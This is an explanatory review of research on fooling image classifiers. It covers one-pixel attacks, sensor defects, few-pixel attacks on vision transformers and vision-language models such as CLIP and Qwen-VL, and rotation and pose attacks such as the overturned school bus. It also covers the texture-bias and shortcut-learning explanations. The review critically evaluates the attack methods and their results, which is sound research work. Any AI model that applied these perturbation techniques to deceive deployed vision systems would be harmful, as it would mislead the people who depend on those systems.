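The researchers then tried the attack on AlexNet with 150 ImageNet photographs and reported success on 16.04%. The photographs had about 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but the search was no longer than before, so a longer one might have found more. AlexNet was a weak network by 2017, with an accuracy of 57.26% on unaltered photographs. It gave the wrong labels an average confidence of only 22.91%. The search had lowered its confidence in the true label without raising its confidence in any particular alternative,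 so the network was closer to having no clear answer than to confidently identifying a frog.

### How the effect of one pixel spreads

A filter of 3 by 3 pixels covers each pixel from nine positions as it slides across the picture. Changing one pixel therefore changes up to nine numbers in each of the first layer's maps. In the second layer it can change 25 numbers per map, and after n such layers it can change (2n + 1)². After 16 layers the affected area is 33 positions wide, more than the width of a CIFAR-10 image, and pooling makes it spread faster. This is how one pixel can affect the whole of a deep network, but the effect might become very weak as it spreads.

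Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, introduced propagation maps to measure how strongly a changed pixel affects each layer of a network. They ran a ResNet on a picture with and without the changed pixel and compared the values in every layer. For each position in a layer, the map shows the largest difference in any filter's output. Suppose three filters give 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7 at some position for the original picture, and 0.9, 1.4 and 0.7 for the altered one. The differences are 0.7, 0.1 and 0, so the map shows 0.7. The formula printed in 2019 would have given 0.1, because it subtracted the new values from the old without taking the absolute value and so missed any increase. The workshop version, *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2020), added the absolute value.

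In a typical successful attack, the effect of the changed pixel began as a small spot and grew until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some values in that layer changed by nearly as much as the largest value it had produced for the original picture.

However, changes that failed to alter the label often spread just as far. Of 1,000 attempts, 318 succeeded, and the average differences were similar for successes and failures. In one failed attempt, the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%. In another, the effect spread similarly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Propagation maps show how far a change spreads, but not why it alters the label of one picture but not another.

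In a simpler and more informative test from the same paper, Vargas and Su searched 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for successful one-pixel changes, excluding images the network already misclassified. They then made the same change elsewhere, either at a random pixel or at one of the eight pixels next to the original. LeNet is an early and much smaller convolutional network.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
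| Original search | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The last two rows cover only the images on which the original search had succeeded. Changing a neighbouring pixel worked about seven times as often as changing a random one for LeNet and ten times as often for ResNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of the picture that a filter covers at one position, rather than a single pixel. This fits the way filters work, since six of the nine positions at which a 3 by 3 filter covers a pixel also cover its neighbour to the right.

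They go too far in arguing that the filter will give the same result for both pixels. Within a shared patch, the filter multiplies the neighbouring pixel by a different weight, so the result can be quite different. The table supports this objection, because moving the change by one pixel made it fail about two thirds of the time.

### Faulty camera pixels

Real cameras also produce pictures with single wrong pixels. *FixPix* (2023) explains that pixel defects are permanent and grow in number as a sensor ages, so a factory list of bad pixels misses later ones. The most common defect is the hot pixel, which adds a false signal that increases with exposure time. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) cites five studies that found no pixel completely stuck at one value. A hot pixel can look stuck if its false signal is strong enough, but in one reviewed study this was true of only 2–3% of defective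 pixels, even at a high sensitivity setting.

A defect in one sensor pixel may also affect more than one pixel in the finished picture. In most colour cameras each sensor pixel measures only red, green or blue, and software estimates the two missing values from the pixels around it. This step spreads one pixel's defect to its neighbours (*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, 2025).

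*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) comes closest to testing the effect of pixel changes that happen by chance. The experiment simulated dead pixels (black), hot pixels (white) and stuck pixels (a random colour) at random places in test pictures, with one to five faults per picture and 25 repetitions. The CIFAR-10 network was 86.92% accurate on clean pictures. Two faulty pixels lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and the largest loss, from hot pixels, was about 6 points.

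Accuracy fell far more on handwritten digits. Two faults lowered it by up to 19 points, and in the worst cases stuck pixels lowered it by roughly 30% and hot pixels by 45%. The digits are white on a plain black background, so a bright dot looks like part of the writing, while a dead pixel usually changes nothing.

The small loss on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the high success rates of the searches, because a search can try many changes on each picture, while a broken sensor makes only one. Suppose a random fault has a 1% chance of changing the label of any given picture. A camera that adds one such fault lowers accuracy by about one point. Someone who can try 100 different faults on the same picture has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of finding one that works. In reality some pictures are much more vulnerable than others, which would lower this figure, but a search would still succeed more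 often than a single random fault.

Training on faulty pictures recovered most of the lost accuracy. When Cavey and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on pictures with two stuck pixels each, its average accuracy was above 86% for all three kinds of fault. However, training on dead pixels made results for hot pixels up to 4% worse.

The experiment still exaggerates the danger, because it gives every tiny picture at least one fault. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) reports 37 defective pixels on a sensor for precise measurements of stars, or 0.00008% of the total, which implies about 46 million pixels. An ordinary classifier receives a much smaller copy of the picture, often 224 by 224 pixels. If the program shrinks the picture by averaging, each pixel of the copy combines about 920 sensor pixels. Even a pure white defect on a black background would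 change that pixel by only 0.3 of a brightness level, which rounds to zero. If the program instead keeps only one pixel in every 920, the chance that it keeps any of the 37 defects is about 4%.

A defect is more dangerous when software cuts a small object out of the picture at full size. The stop sign in the earlier example, 15 pixels wide at a distance of 50 m, fills at most 225 pixels. At the same defect rate, the chance that a defect falls on the sign is about 1 in 5,600 for any one frame. The defect would also have to land in a vulnerable place with a harmful colour, and the sign moves across the sensor as the vehicle approaches. Cheaper or older sensors may have many more defects, so these figures are rough, but the 2017 result seems very unlikely to occur by accident. Someone trying to reproduce it deliberately would need access to the digital picture after the camera has taken it.

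### Few-pixel tests on newer models

Later researchers mostly made the search faster or let it change more pixels. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a random search that changes a few pixels in ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. It succeeded on up to 98.2% of images for a version of VGG-16 and 95.8% for ResNet-50, so using large images does little to stop an attacker who can change more than one pixel. Other researchers worked on training methods that come with a proof that the classifier resists changes to a few pixels.

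Vision transformers began to replace convolutional networks in about 2020. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and can combine information from any two patches in each layer. The effect of one pixel therefore doesn't have to spread gradually from neighbour to neighbour.

Early tests disagreed about whether this makes transformers more vulnerable. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* allowed changes to about 0.5% of the pixels, or 256 in a standard ImageNet picture, and concluded that transformers were less robust than ResNets. These are some of the accuracies in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021):

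| Model | Unaltered images | About 0.5% of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 224-pixel input | 88.70% | 5.98% |
| Vision transformer, 384-pixel input | 90.03% | 3.32% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38% | 13.95% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.71% | 23.59% |
| Wide ResNet | 87.04% | 1.33% |

The conclusion holds for the two ordinary ResNets, but the Wide ResNet, a variant with more filters per layer, did worse than either transformer. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion using a different search, which chose pixels based on the models' weights. In its test of only 100 altered pictures, plain transformers resisted the attack better than convolutional networks did, but transformers with added convolutional layers did not. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also treats transformers as more robust when only a few pixels change, and focuses on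 altering a whole patch instead. These results do not settle which type of model is safer, because the searches and limits were so different.

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, have had even fewer tests of this kind. *Breach in the Shield* (2025) describes a way to find the pixels such a model is most sensitive to. In its example, Qwen-VL correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a food chain, choosing "bat star" with a probability of 0.72. After a change to sensitive parts of the picture, that probability fell to 0.43 and the model chose "kelp". This is a single question, and the model's confidence was not very high even before the change.

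In a larger test from March 2026, Hu, Han and colleagues (*XSPA*) changed only the pixels in a fixed pattern, a thin X covering 1,532 pixels, or 1.04% of a 384-by-384 picture. They chose the colours using one CLIP-style model whose weights they had access to, then tested the altered pictures on other models. On 300 photographs of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 93% to 40.67% for OpenAI's CLIP and from 97% to 30% for another version, OpenCLIP. Descriptions of the pictures and answers to questions about them also became less accurate, as judged by GPT-4.

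Hu and colleagues call the change imperceptible, but when they had another model, GPT-4o, rate how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, the average fell from 3.65 for the originals to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the altered versions. The change also involved 1,532 pixels, far more than one. The models that described pictures and answered questions, such as LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, date from 2023 and are far behind those of late 2026.

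In October 2026, Morshed, Islam and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published since 2017 in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*. Their claim that changing one pixel "can reliably induce high-confidence misclassification" is too strong. The search for such a pixel failed on about two fifths of the pictures that even LeNet had classified correctly, and on most of those that larger networks had classified correctly. The review is more useful as a record of what researchers have tested. Nearly all the studies used convolutional networks, often with very small pictures, and only two provided complete code. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no study with standard measurements for vision transformers or for the part of CLIP that processes pictures, and they warn that this gap is not evidence that newer models are either safer or more vulnerable.

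## 2017 to 2019: Rotated images and the overturned school bus

A camera can tilt and a bus can roll over in a crash, so rotation, unlike a chosen one-pixel change, needs no access to the digital picture. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated and shifted flat pictures. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues turned computer models of school buses, fire trucks and other objects in three dimensions. The classifiers in both experiments, all now long out of date, made many errors.

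### Turning a picture and turning an object

When a program rotates a flat picture, it moves the pixels without adding anything new to the scene. Let u be a pixel's distance to the right of the centre and v its distance above it. A rotation by the angle θ followed by a shift of (a, b) moves the pixel to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

For example, a rotation of 30 degrees with no shift moves a pixel from (10, 0) to (8.66, 5). Most new positions fall between grid points, so the program fills each grid point with a weighted average of the nearest four pixels. The corners of the picture move out of the frame and leave gaps, which the program has to fill with something, such as black.

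Turning an object in space differs from rotating an image because it reveals other surfaces. If a bus rolls onto its side, a photograph may show the roof or the axles where the windows used to be. A photograph of the side of a bus doesn't show its underside, so rearranging its pixels can't produce the new view. Researchers need either real photographs from unusual angles or a three-dimensional model.

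In an intermediate case, the object rotates like a clock hand while the background stays upright. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that most networks did only slightly better on this than on objects turned in space. Each study still needs to define "rotation". *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), a test of vision-language models, uses the word for turning an object about its own vertical axis and excludes rotating the image.

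### Rotations of up to 30 degrees

Engstrom and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width and height, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with reporting in 2015 that small rotations cause errors, and their own contribution was to compare several ways of searching for the worst rotation and shift.

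The most thorough method was a grid search, which tried 31 angles, 5 sideways shifts and 5 vertical shifts in every combination. That makes 775 versions of each picture, and the network had to classify all of them correctly to get credit for the picture. A quicker method tried only ten random versions. A third followed the gradient, repeatedly adjusting the angle and shift in the direction that increased the network's loss. These are the accuracies for two ResNets:

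| Version of each picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of 10 random versions | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 775 versions | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The second row is the best guide to what might happen by accident. One random change lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 13 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is the basis for the paper's statement that small random changes can lower accuracy by up to 30%. The 2.80% in the last row is the share of pictures for which none of the 775 versions fooled the network, so it doesn't mean that the network misclassified 97% of rotated pictures.

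Some pictures were much more vulnerable than others. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 60.93% chance of being classified correctly after each random change, only 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%, would be classified correctly all ten times. In fact, 20.13% were. The angles that caused errors also didn't form one continuous range, so a network could misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one and then misclassify it again at a still larger one.

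This uneven pattern explains why the gradient search did poorly. The method reliably finds harmful changes to individual pixels, but here its 200 steps did about as well as a single random guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift and found many small peaks. A search that always moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, which is often a low one.

Rotating a picture cuts off part of the scene and leaves gaps, which the program fills with black. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers put each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on pictures in this form. Accuracy in the grid search was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it fell to 15.38%. Filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture did not solve the problem either, with CIFAR-10 accuracy at 5.37%, compared with 8.08% for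 black. The 8.08% figure should match the 2.80% in the table, so the percentages are uncertain by several points.

Rotating a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which also blurs it slightly. This blur can't explain the errors from shifts alone on ImageNet, where the five evenly spaced shifts in each direction are whole numbers of pixels and need no averaging. Shifting without rotating lowered accuracy to 60.42% in the worst case.

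### Training against pixel changes and rotations

By 2017 researchers could make a network more resistant to small pixel changes by training it on adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this also helped with rotation. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples with a limited L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single value in the picture. Its accuracy in the grid search was 6.02%, only slightly higher than the ordinary network's 2.80%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 80.21%. On handwritten digits, the same kind of training reduced accuracy in the grid search from 26.02% to 1.20%.

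Even a small rotation can turn black pixels white along the edges of a pattern. That is a very large change as measured by L-infinity, so a network trained to tolerate tiny changes in pixel values hasn't been trained on anything like it. When the researchers combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the separate losses.

Adding randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training set worked well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet. Accuracy in the grid search rose to 58.90% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it rose by only 1.5 points, to 32.90%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 10 points. The researchers got better results by generating ten random versions of each training picture and training on the one with the highest loss. They also had the network classify several randomly rotated copies of each test picture and return the most common label.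 Together these methods raised accuracy in the grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, but training took about six times as long.

### Thirty objects and six numbers

Alcorn and colleagues, at Auburn University and Adobe, wanted to find poses in which an ImageNet classifier would misclassify an object. A pose is an object's position and orientation relative to the camera. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class. Most were vehicles, such as a school bus, a jeep and a fire truck. The others were objects that might appear near a road, including a traffic light, a park bench, an umbrella and a bald eagle.

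Each 3D model is a list of triangles with a photographic surface, and the school bus has 6,244 triangles. Six numbers describe its pose. Three give its position sideways (x), vertically (y) and in depth (z), and the other three are angles. Yaw turns the bus as if on a turntable, pitch raises or lowers its nose, and roll tips it onto its side. The program rotates every corner of every triangle by the roll, then the pitch, then the yaw, and then moves it to the new position.

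If one corner of the roof is at (1, 2, 4), measured from the centre of the bus, a roll of 90 degrees moves it to (−2, 1, 4), so a point that was high on the bus is out to one side. Moving the bus 10 units away from the camera then changes the third number to −6. A program called a renderer works out which triangles are visible from the camera and draws them as a flat picture. The surface, lighting and camera stay the same, and the background is a plain grey, the average colour of ImageNet photographs.

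The pose space is the set of all allowed combinations of the six numbers. Alcorn and colleagues allowed each angle to be anything from 0 to 360 degrees and the object's centre to be anywhere in the frame, across a wide range of depths. They generated 90 million pictures by drawing a million random poses for each object under each of three lighting conditions. They classified the pictures with Google's Inception-v3, a convolutional network with a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet.

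On a separate set of ordinary, upright views of the same objects, Inception-v3 was 83.23% accurate. Over the whole pose space, its median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.09%. The results for individual objects varied widely:

| Object | Correct over the whole pose space |
|---|---|
| Jeep | 0.29% |
| Minivan | 0.66% |
| School bus | 3.48% |
| Fire truck | 4.31% |
| Traffic light | 14.95% |
| Street sign | 26.32% |
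| Umbrella | 49.88% |

The mean was 7.1%, more than twice the median, because accuracy was much higher for a few objects than for the rest. Lighting made little difference. For a typical object, accuracy varied by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst lighting.

The errors weren't confined to similar vehicles. Over all the objects and poses, the network gave 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels at least once. The best-known examples come from the paper's opening illustration, which Alcorn and colleagues published with the network's labels and confidences:

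| Object | Ordinary view | Two unusual poses of the model | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | school bus (1.00) | garbage truck (0.99), punching bag (1.00) | snowplow (0.92) |
| Motor scooter | motor scooter (0.99) | parachute (1.00), bobsled (1.00) | parachute (0.54) |
| Fire truck | fire truck (0.99) | school bus (0.98), fireboat (0.98) | bobsled (0.79) |

The "snowplow" was a real school bus that had overturned. Unlike in these examples, the network was usually unsure when it was wrong. Its median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones.

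### What the 3.09% measures

Rotation accounts for only part of the fall from 83.23% to 3.09%. The researchers got the higher figure from 36 views of each object, turning it only on its vertical axis at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, with a white background and different lighting. They had also chosen the 30 models partly because Inception-v3 recognised them, which favoured a high score on ordinary views.

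The random poses covered a depth of 28 units. In a second renderer, which the researchers set up to match the first closely, objects were 2 to 30 units from the camera. If the main experiment used the same distances, nearly four fifths of the poses were further away than any of the ordinary views. A bus that filled a picture 299 pixels wide at 4 units would be about 40 pixels wide at 30. A bus could also be so close that one panel filled the picture. Because only the object's centre had to be in the frame, large parts of it could be outside. The correct answers were concentrated among poses near the camera.

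The pose space also contains very few upright objects. An object is upright only if its pitch and roll are both near zero, or both near 180 degrees, which leaves it upright but facing the other way. A network that recognised every object tilted by less than 22.5 degrees in pitch and in roll, at any distance, and failed on everything else would have an accuracy of 2 × (45/360)², or 3.1%, almost exactly the published median. Inception-v3 did not follow this rule, but the calculation shows that a network can handle ordinary poses perfectly and still score very low over the whole pose space.

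Drawing each angle evenly also produces too many vehicles standing almost on end. If a vehicle's nose lies along its roll axis, it points within 30 degrees of straight up or down in a third of the samples, compared with 13% if every direction in space were equally likely. The failure rate therefore depends on how the researchers sampled the poses, and doesn't estimate how often such failures would occur with a camera on a road.

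Strict labels lowered the scores too. ImageNet has separate classes for minivan, minibus, police van and moving van, and Inception-v3 scored below 1% on all four. A person who saw only the underside could plausibly confuse some of them.

An experiment with balls is the best evidence that distance and the plain background did not cause all the errors. The researchers repeated the random search with three soccer balls, and Inception-v3 misclassified them only 4% to 5% of the time. A soccer ball looks much the same from every side, so rotating it barely changes the image. The network misclassified a volleyball and a ping-pong ball more often (47% and 48%), but many of its wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

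Abbas and Deny later used the same software to separate the effect of rotation from that of size. They tested 38 networks on 17 objects that stayed at a fixed distance and turned about one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 points, depending on the network. When they turned the objects about all three axes and also made them smaller, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. Rotation alone caused errors, but the largest losses occurred only with other changes.

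Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to people, but they didn't test any people on them. Their study therefore can't distinguish errors that a person would avoid from pictures that nobody could identify. They acknowledge part of this problem in their discussion, where they call assigning an arbitrary pose to a class an "ill-posed task". Later experiments tested both people and newer models on unusual poses.

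### An error after turning by eight degrees

A second experiment measured how much an object had to move before Inception-v3 mislabeled it. For each object, the researchers took 100 random poses that the model had classified correctly. They gave one of the six numbers 100 new random values and kept the other five fixed. The table shows medians over the 30 objects.

| Number changed | New values that caused an error | Typical smallest change that caused one |
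|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17 degrees |

The starting poses for the eight-degree tilts came from the random search, so the result does not show that tilting a normally parked bus that far makes it unrecognisable. Many of the poses were already unusual, and the network's typical confidence in its correct answers was only 0.41, so a small change could easily make it wrong. The network was right 83.23% of the time on ordinary views, in which upright objects turned through a full circle, which suggests that the starting point matters a great deal.

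Press coverage conflated the two experiments. Gizmodo reported that the network misclassified objects 97% of the time after slight changes in position. That figure covers the full range of poses, including buses that are upside down or far away. In the same article, Nguyen, one of the researchers, says that to get a fire truck classified as a "school bus", "you just need to rotate it a little bit". That is true of some poses, but the median results don't show how common such confident errors are after a small rotation.

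### Searching for a particular wrong label

Random poses show how widespread the errors are, but Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label, such as "punching bag" for the bus. Each search began by trying 300 random poses, 10 at each of 30 depths, and keeping the one that gave the highest confidence in the target label.

From there, one method followed the gradient. Most renderers can't compute this directly, because a pixel's colour jumps when the edge of a triangle crosses it. The researchers estimated it by making tiny changes to each number. Suppose raising the pitch slightly gives a loss of 2.2996 for the target label, and lowering it slightly gives 2.3004. If the two settings are 0.001 apart, the slope is −0.0008 / 0.001 = −0.8. The loss falls as the pitch rises, so the program raises the pitch a little. It adjusted all the numbers this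 way over 100 steps.

This method produced the target label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search that focused on the two most promising depths. The comparison favours the gradient method because it used more runs of the network at each step. The program described a pose with nine numbers, including the sine and cosine of each angle, and estimating all the slopes took 18 runs, while a random search needs only one run for each new pose. The targets were the 50 wrong labels that had appeared most often for each object, so both methods were searching for errors known to exist.

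A third method used a differentiable renderer, which smooths the jumps in colour so that the program can calculate the gradient directly. It succeeded in only 32% of attempts, although differences in the set-up prevent a direct comparison with the other two. The researchers found its gradients very noisy.

These results seem to conflict with those of Engstrom and colleagues, whose gradient search did no better than a random guess. The starting points may explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random rotation, where the search could easily get stuck at a poor local optimum. Alcorn and colleagues started from the best of 300 poses, so their search only had to improve on an already promising pose.

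### The same poses on other models

The researchers also tested whether other models made errors on the same poses. For each object, they selected 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. The median error rate on these pictures was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. In another part of the study, AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so selecting poses that Inception-v3 got wrong could hardly raise AlexNet's error rate. When AlexNet was wrong, it also gave the same label as Inception-v3 only 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 27.7% of the time. The results suggest that all three networks failed over most of the pose space, but provide little evidence about whether they failed for the same reason.

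The test of YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, is more informative because it includes a proper comparison. *Strike (with) a Pose* reports results for 13 objects that the detector recognised well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 was right on 81.03% of random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.50% of those it had misclassified.

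YOLOv3 did worst on the school bus. It detected the bus correctly in all 36 ordinary views, but in only 4 of the 1,350 misclassified poses. Strict labels can't explain these failures, because the detector had a single class for all buses. YOLOv3 did much better on the umbrella, which it recognised in 67.19% of the misclassified poses.

### A repair that hardly helped with new objects

Training on blurred photographs had recovered most of the accuracy lost to blur. Alcorn and colleagues tried a similar repair for unusual poses. They trained AlexNet, instead of Inception-v3, on the ImageNet training set plus 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of the 30 objects. They then tested it on a million random poses of each object. The test also included seven 3D models that the network had not seen, each from the same class as one of the 30. In the table, percentages are medians, and high-confidence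 errors have a confidence of at least 0.7.

| | Original AlexNet | After training on unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, same 30 objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors, 7 new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| High-confidence errors, same 30 objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| High-confidence errors, 7 new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network had learned to recognise one particular school bus from nearly any angle, but this helped little with a different bus. Accuracy on the new objects rose only from 0.19% to 10.8%.

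The set-up made it easy for the network to classify the new pictures without learning the objects' shapes. Alcorn and colleagues put the pictures into 30 extra classes, all with the same grey background, so the network could use the background to recognise that a picture belonged to one of those classes. It then only had to tell 30 objects apart, which it might do by colour or surface pattern. If so, a different bus with different paintwork would not match what it had learned.

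The retrained network's 6.7% error rate on random poses is also some evidence against the objection that many of the objects were too small or too close to recognise. These poses covered the same pose space as before, so most of the pictures must have contained enough information to distinguish the 30 objects from each other. That is easier than recognising an unfamiliar bus from below, so the result doesn't prove that a person could have named every object.

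The experiment used only one model for each class, so it was too small to show whether this kind of training can work. The researchers suggested that many more models might help, but noted that no large public collection of sufficient quality existed. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) later built a set of 1,000 models from 100 classes and reported a significant improvement on unseen objects in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*.

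### Real photographs from unusual angles

The errors might have come from the renderer, because 3D models can look wrong in ways that affect a network but not a person. To check this, Alcorn and colleagues found 150 photographs on the internet that Inception-v3 misclassified, five for each object. They rendered each model in the same pose as the object in the photograph and ran the network on the result. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the rendered copies of photographs that looked unlike those in ImageNet, such as ones of overturned vehicles. It correctly classified about 45% of the copies of photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the models were sometimes easier for it to recognise than the real objects.

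The researchers also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from unusual angles, and found frames that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence. In both checks, they started from known failures or deliberately searched for failures. The results show that these errors occur with real cameras and objects, but not how often.

Alcorn and colleagues concluded that networks like Inception-v3 classified images well but were "still far from true object recognition". The school bus example supports this view better than the 3.09% figure does, because a person who knows what a school bus is would be unlikely to call an overturned one a snowplow, although the researchers didn't test this.

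They also looked for the unusual poses in the training data. For each picture in a random sample of misclassified ones, they searched the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training photographs of the same class for the five most similar, as measured by AlexNet's internal values. For the phone, the school bus and the garbage truck, the closest matches mostly showed the object in quite different poses. The photographers had worked from the usual angles, so the network had few chances to learn what the underside of a bus looks like. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, an article for Adobe, describes one possible remedy, which is to train on pictures taken from the viewpoint of cars and trucks instead of relying on photographs that people chose to take.

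## From 2018: Why small changes alter the label

Missing viewpoints in the training photographs are only one explanation for these errors. Other researchers blamed the visual cues that networks learn, the way a network shrinks its feature maps from layer to layer, or the geometry of the set of all possible images. Most of these explanations were first proposed for one kind of failure, and not all of them apply to the others.

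### Gaps in the training photographs

Vasiljevic and colleagues pointed out that ImageNet's photographs were mostly sharp, and Alcorn and colleagues found few unusual poses among them. If a network learns to tolerate only the kinds of variation in its training set, blur and odd angles should both cause errors.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested this idea with much smaller changes. They marked the eyes by hand in photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. They then shifted 1,000 random ImageNet validation images by one pixel and recorded how often a network's top label changed. The label almost never changed for images that closely resembled their ten nearest matches in the training set, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least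 typical images.

Another possible explanation for this correlation is that networks tend to be less confident about unusual pictures, and a small change can more easily alter the label when confidence is low. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted how stable other networks were on the same picture, though less well than similarity to the training set did.

An experiment on picture size gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and shifted it by one pixel. The label changed about 10% of the time when the picture nearly filled the network's input, as in training, but the newer networks changed their label about 30% of the time when the picture was only about 100 pixels wide.

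Gaps in the data can only partly explain these errors, because a network must also fail to generalise across them. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on unusual poses, for example, but it still misclassified most poses of new objects. That result depends on which visual cues the network used.

### Texture and other shortcuts

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that networks relied mainly on surface patterns such as fur. They used a program to redraw one picture with the fine patterns of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

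The team made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories and showed them to ten people for a fraction of a second each. The people and the networks had to choose one category. This table counts only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Matched the shape | Matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
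| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A network can score well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape. Brendel and Bethge tested a modified ResNet-50 that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not use how distant patches were arranged. Its top-5 accuracy was still 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

Part of the same group extended the argument beyond texture in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual test images but fails under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the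 shapes. Testing it on held-out pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal this, but the network failed when the researchers moved the stars and moons.

Geirhos and colleagues also give real examples of shortcuts. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had partly learned to identify the hospital, sometimes from a metal token on the scan. This helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. The researchers also connect shortcuts to errors under blur, noise, shifts and rotation, but they qualify the link to adversarial examples with "at least partly".

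This definition explains little by itself, because any rule that passes the usual test but fails an altered one is a shortcut, whatever the reason. The metal token example is a good explanation because researchers identified the misleading cue. For ImageNet classifiers, the proposed cue is texture, but two recent studies dispute the evidence for it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the shapes and textures in the mixed pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance agreement), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have chosen the shape so often in 2018 partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

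The scoring also leaves out how often the networks gave some other answer. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the average network gave the shape's label 4% of the time and the texture's label 21% of the time. With a short list of permitted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape therefore accounts for 16% of the answers that matched either shape or texture with the full list, and 40% with the short one. The networks favoured texture with both lists, but how strongly they favoured it depends heavily on the list.

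In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time in 800 pictures, rather than setting two cues against each other. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the main edges. To disrupt local shapes, such as an eye or a wheel, they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid disrupted only the overall shape.

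A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after the smoothing and 83% after the coarse shuffle, but only 28% after the fine shuffle, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mostly on local shape. A ResNet-50 with a newer training method kept 62% after the fine shuffle, so the weakness can be reduced without changing the network's design.

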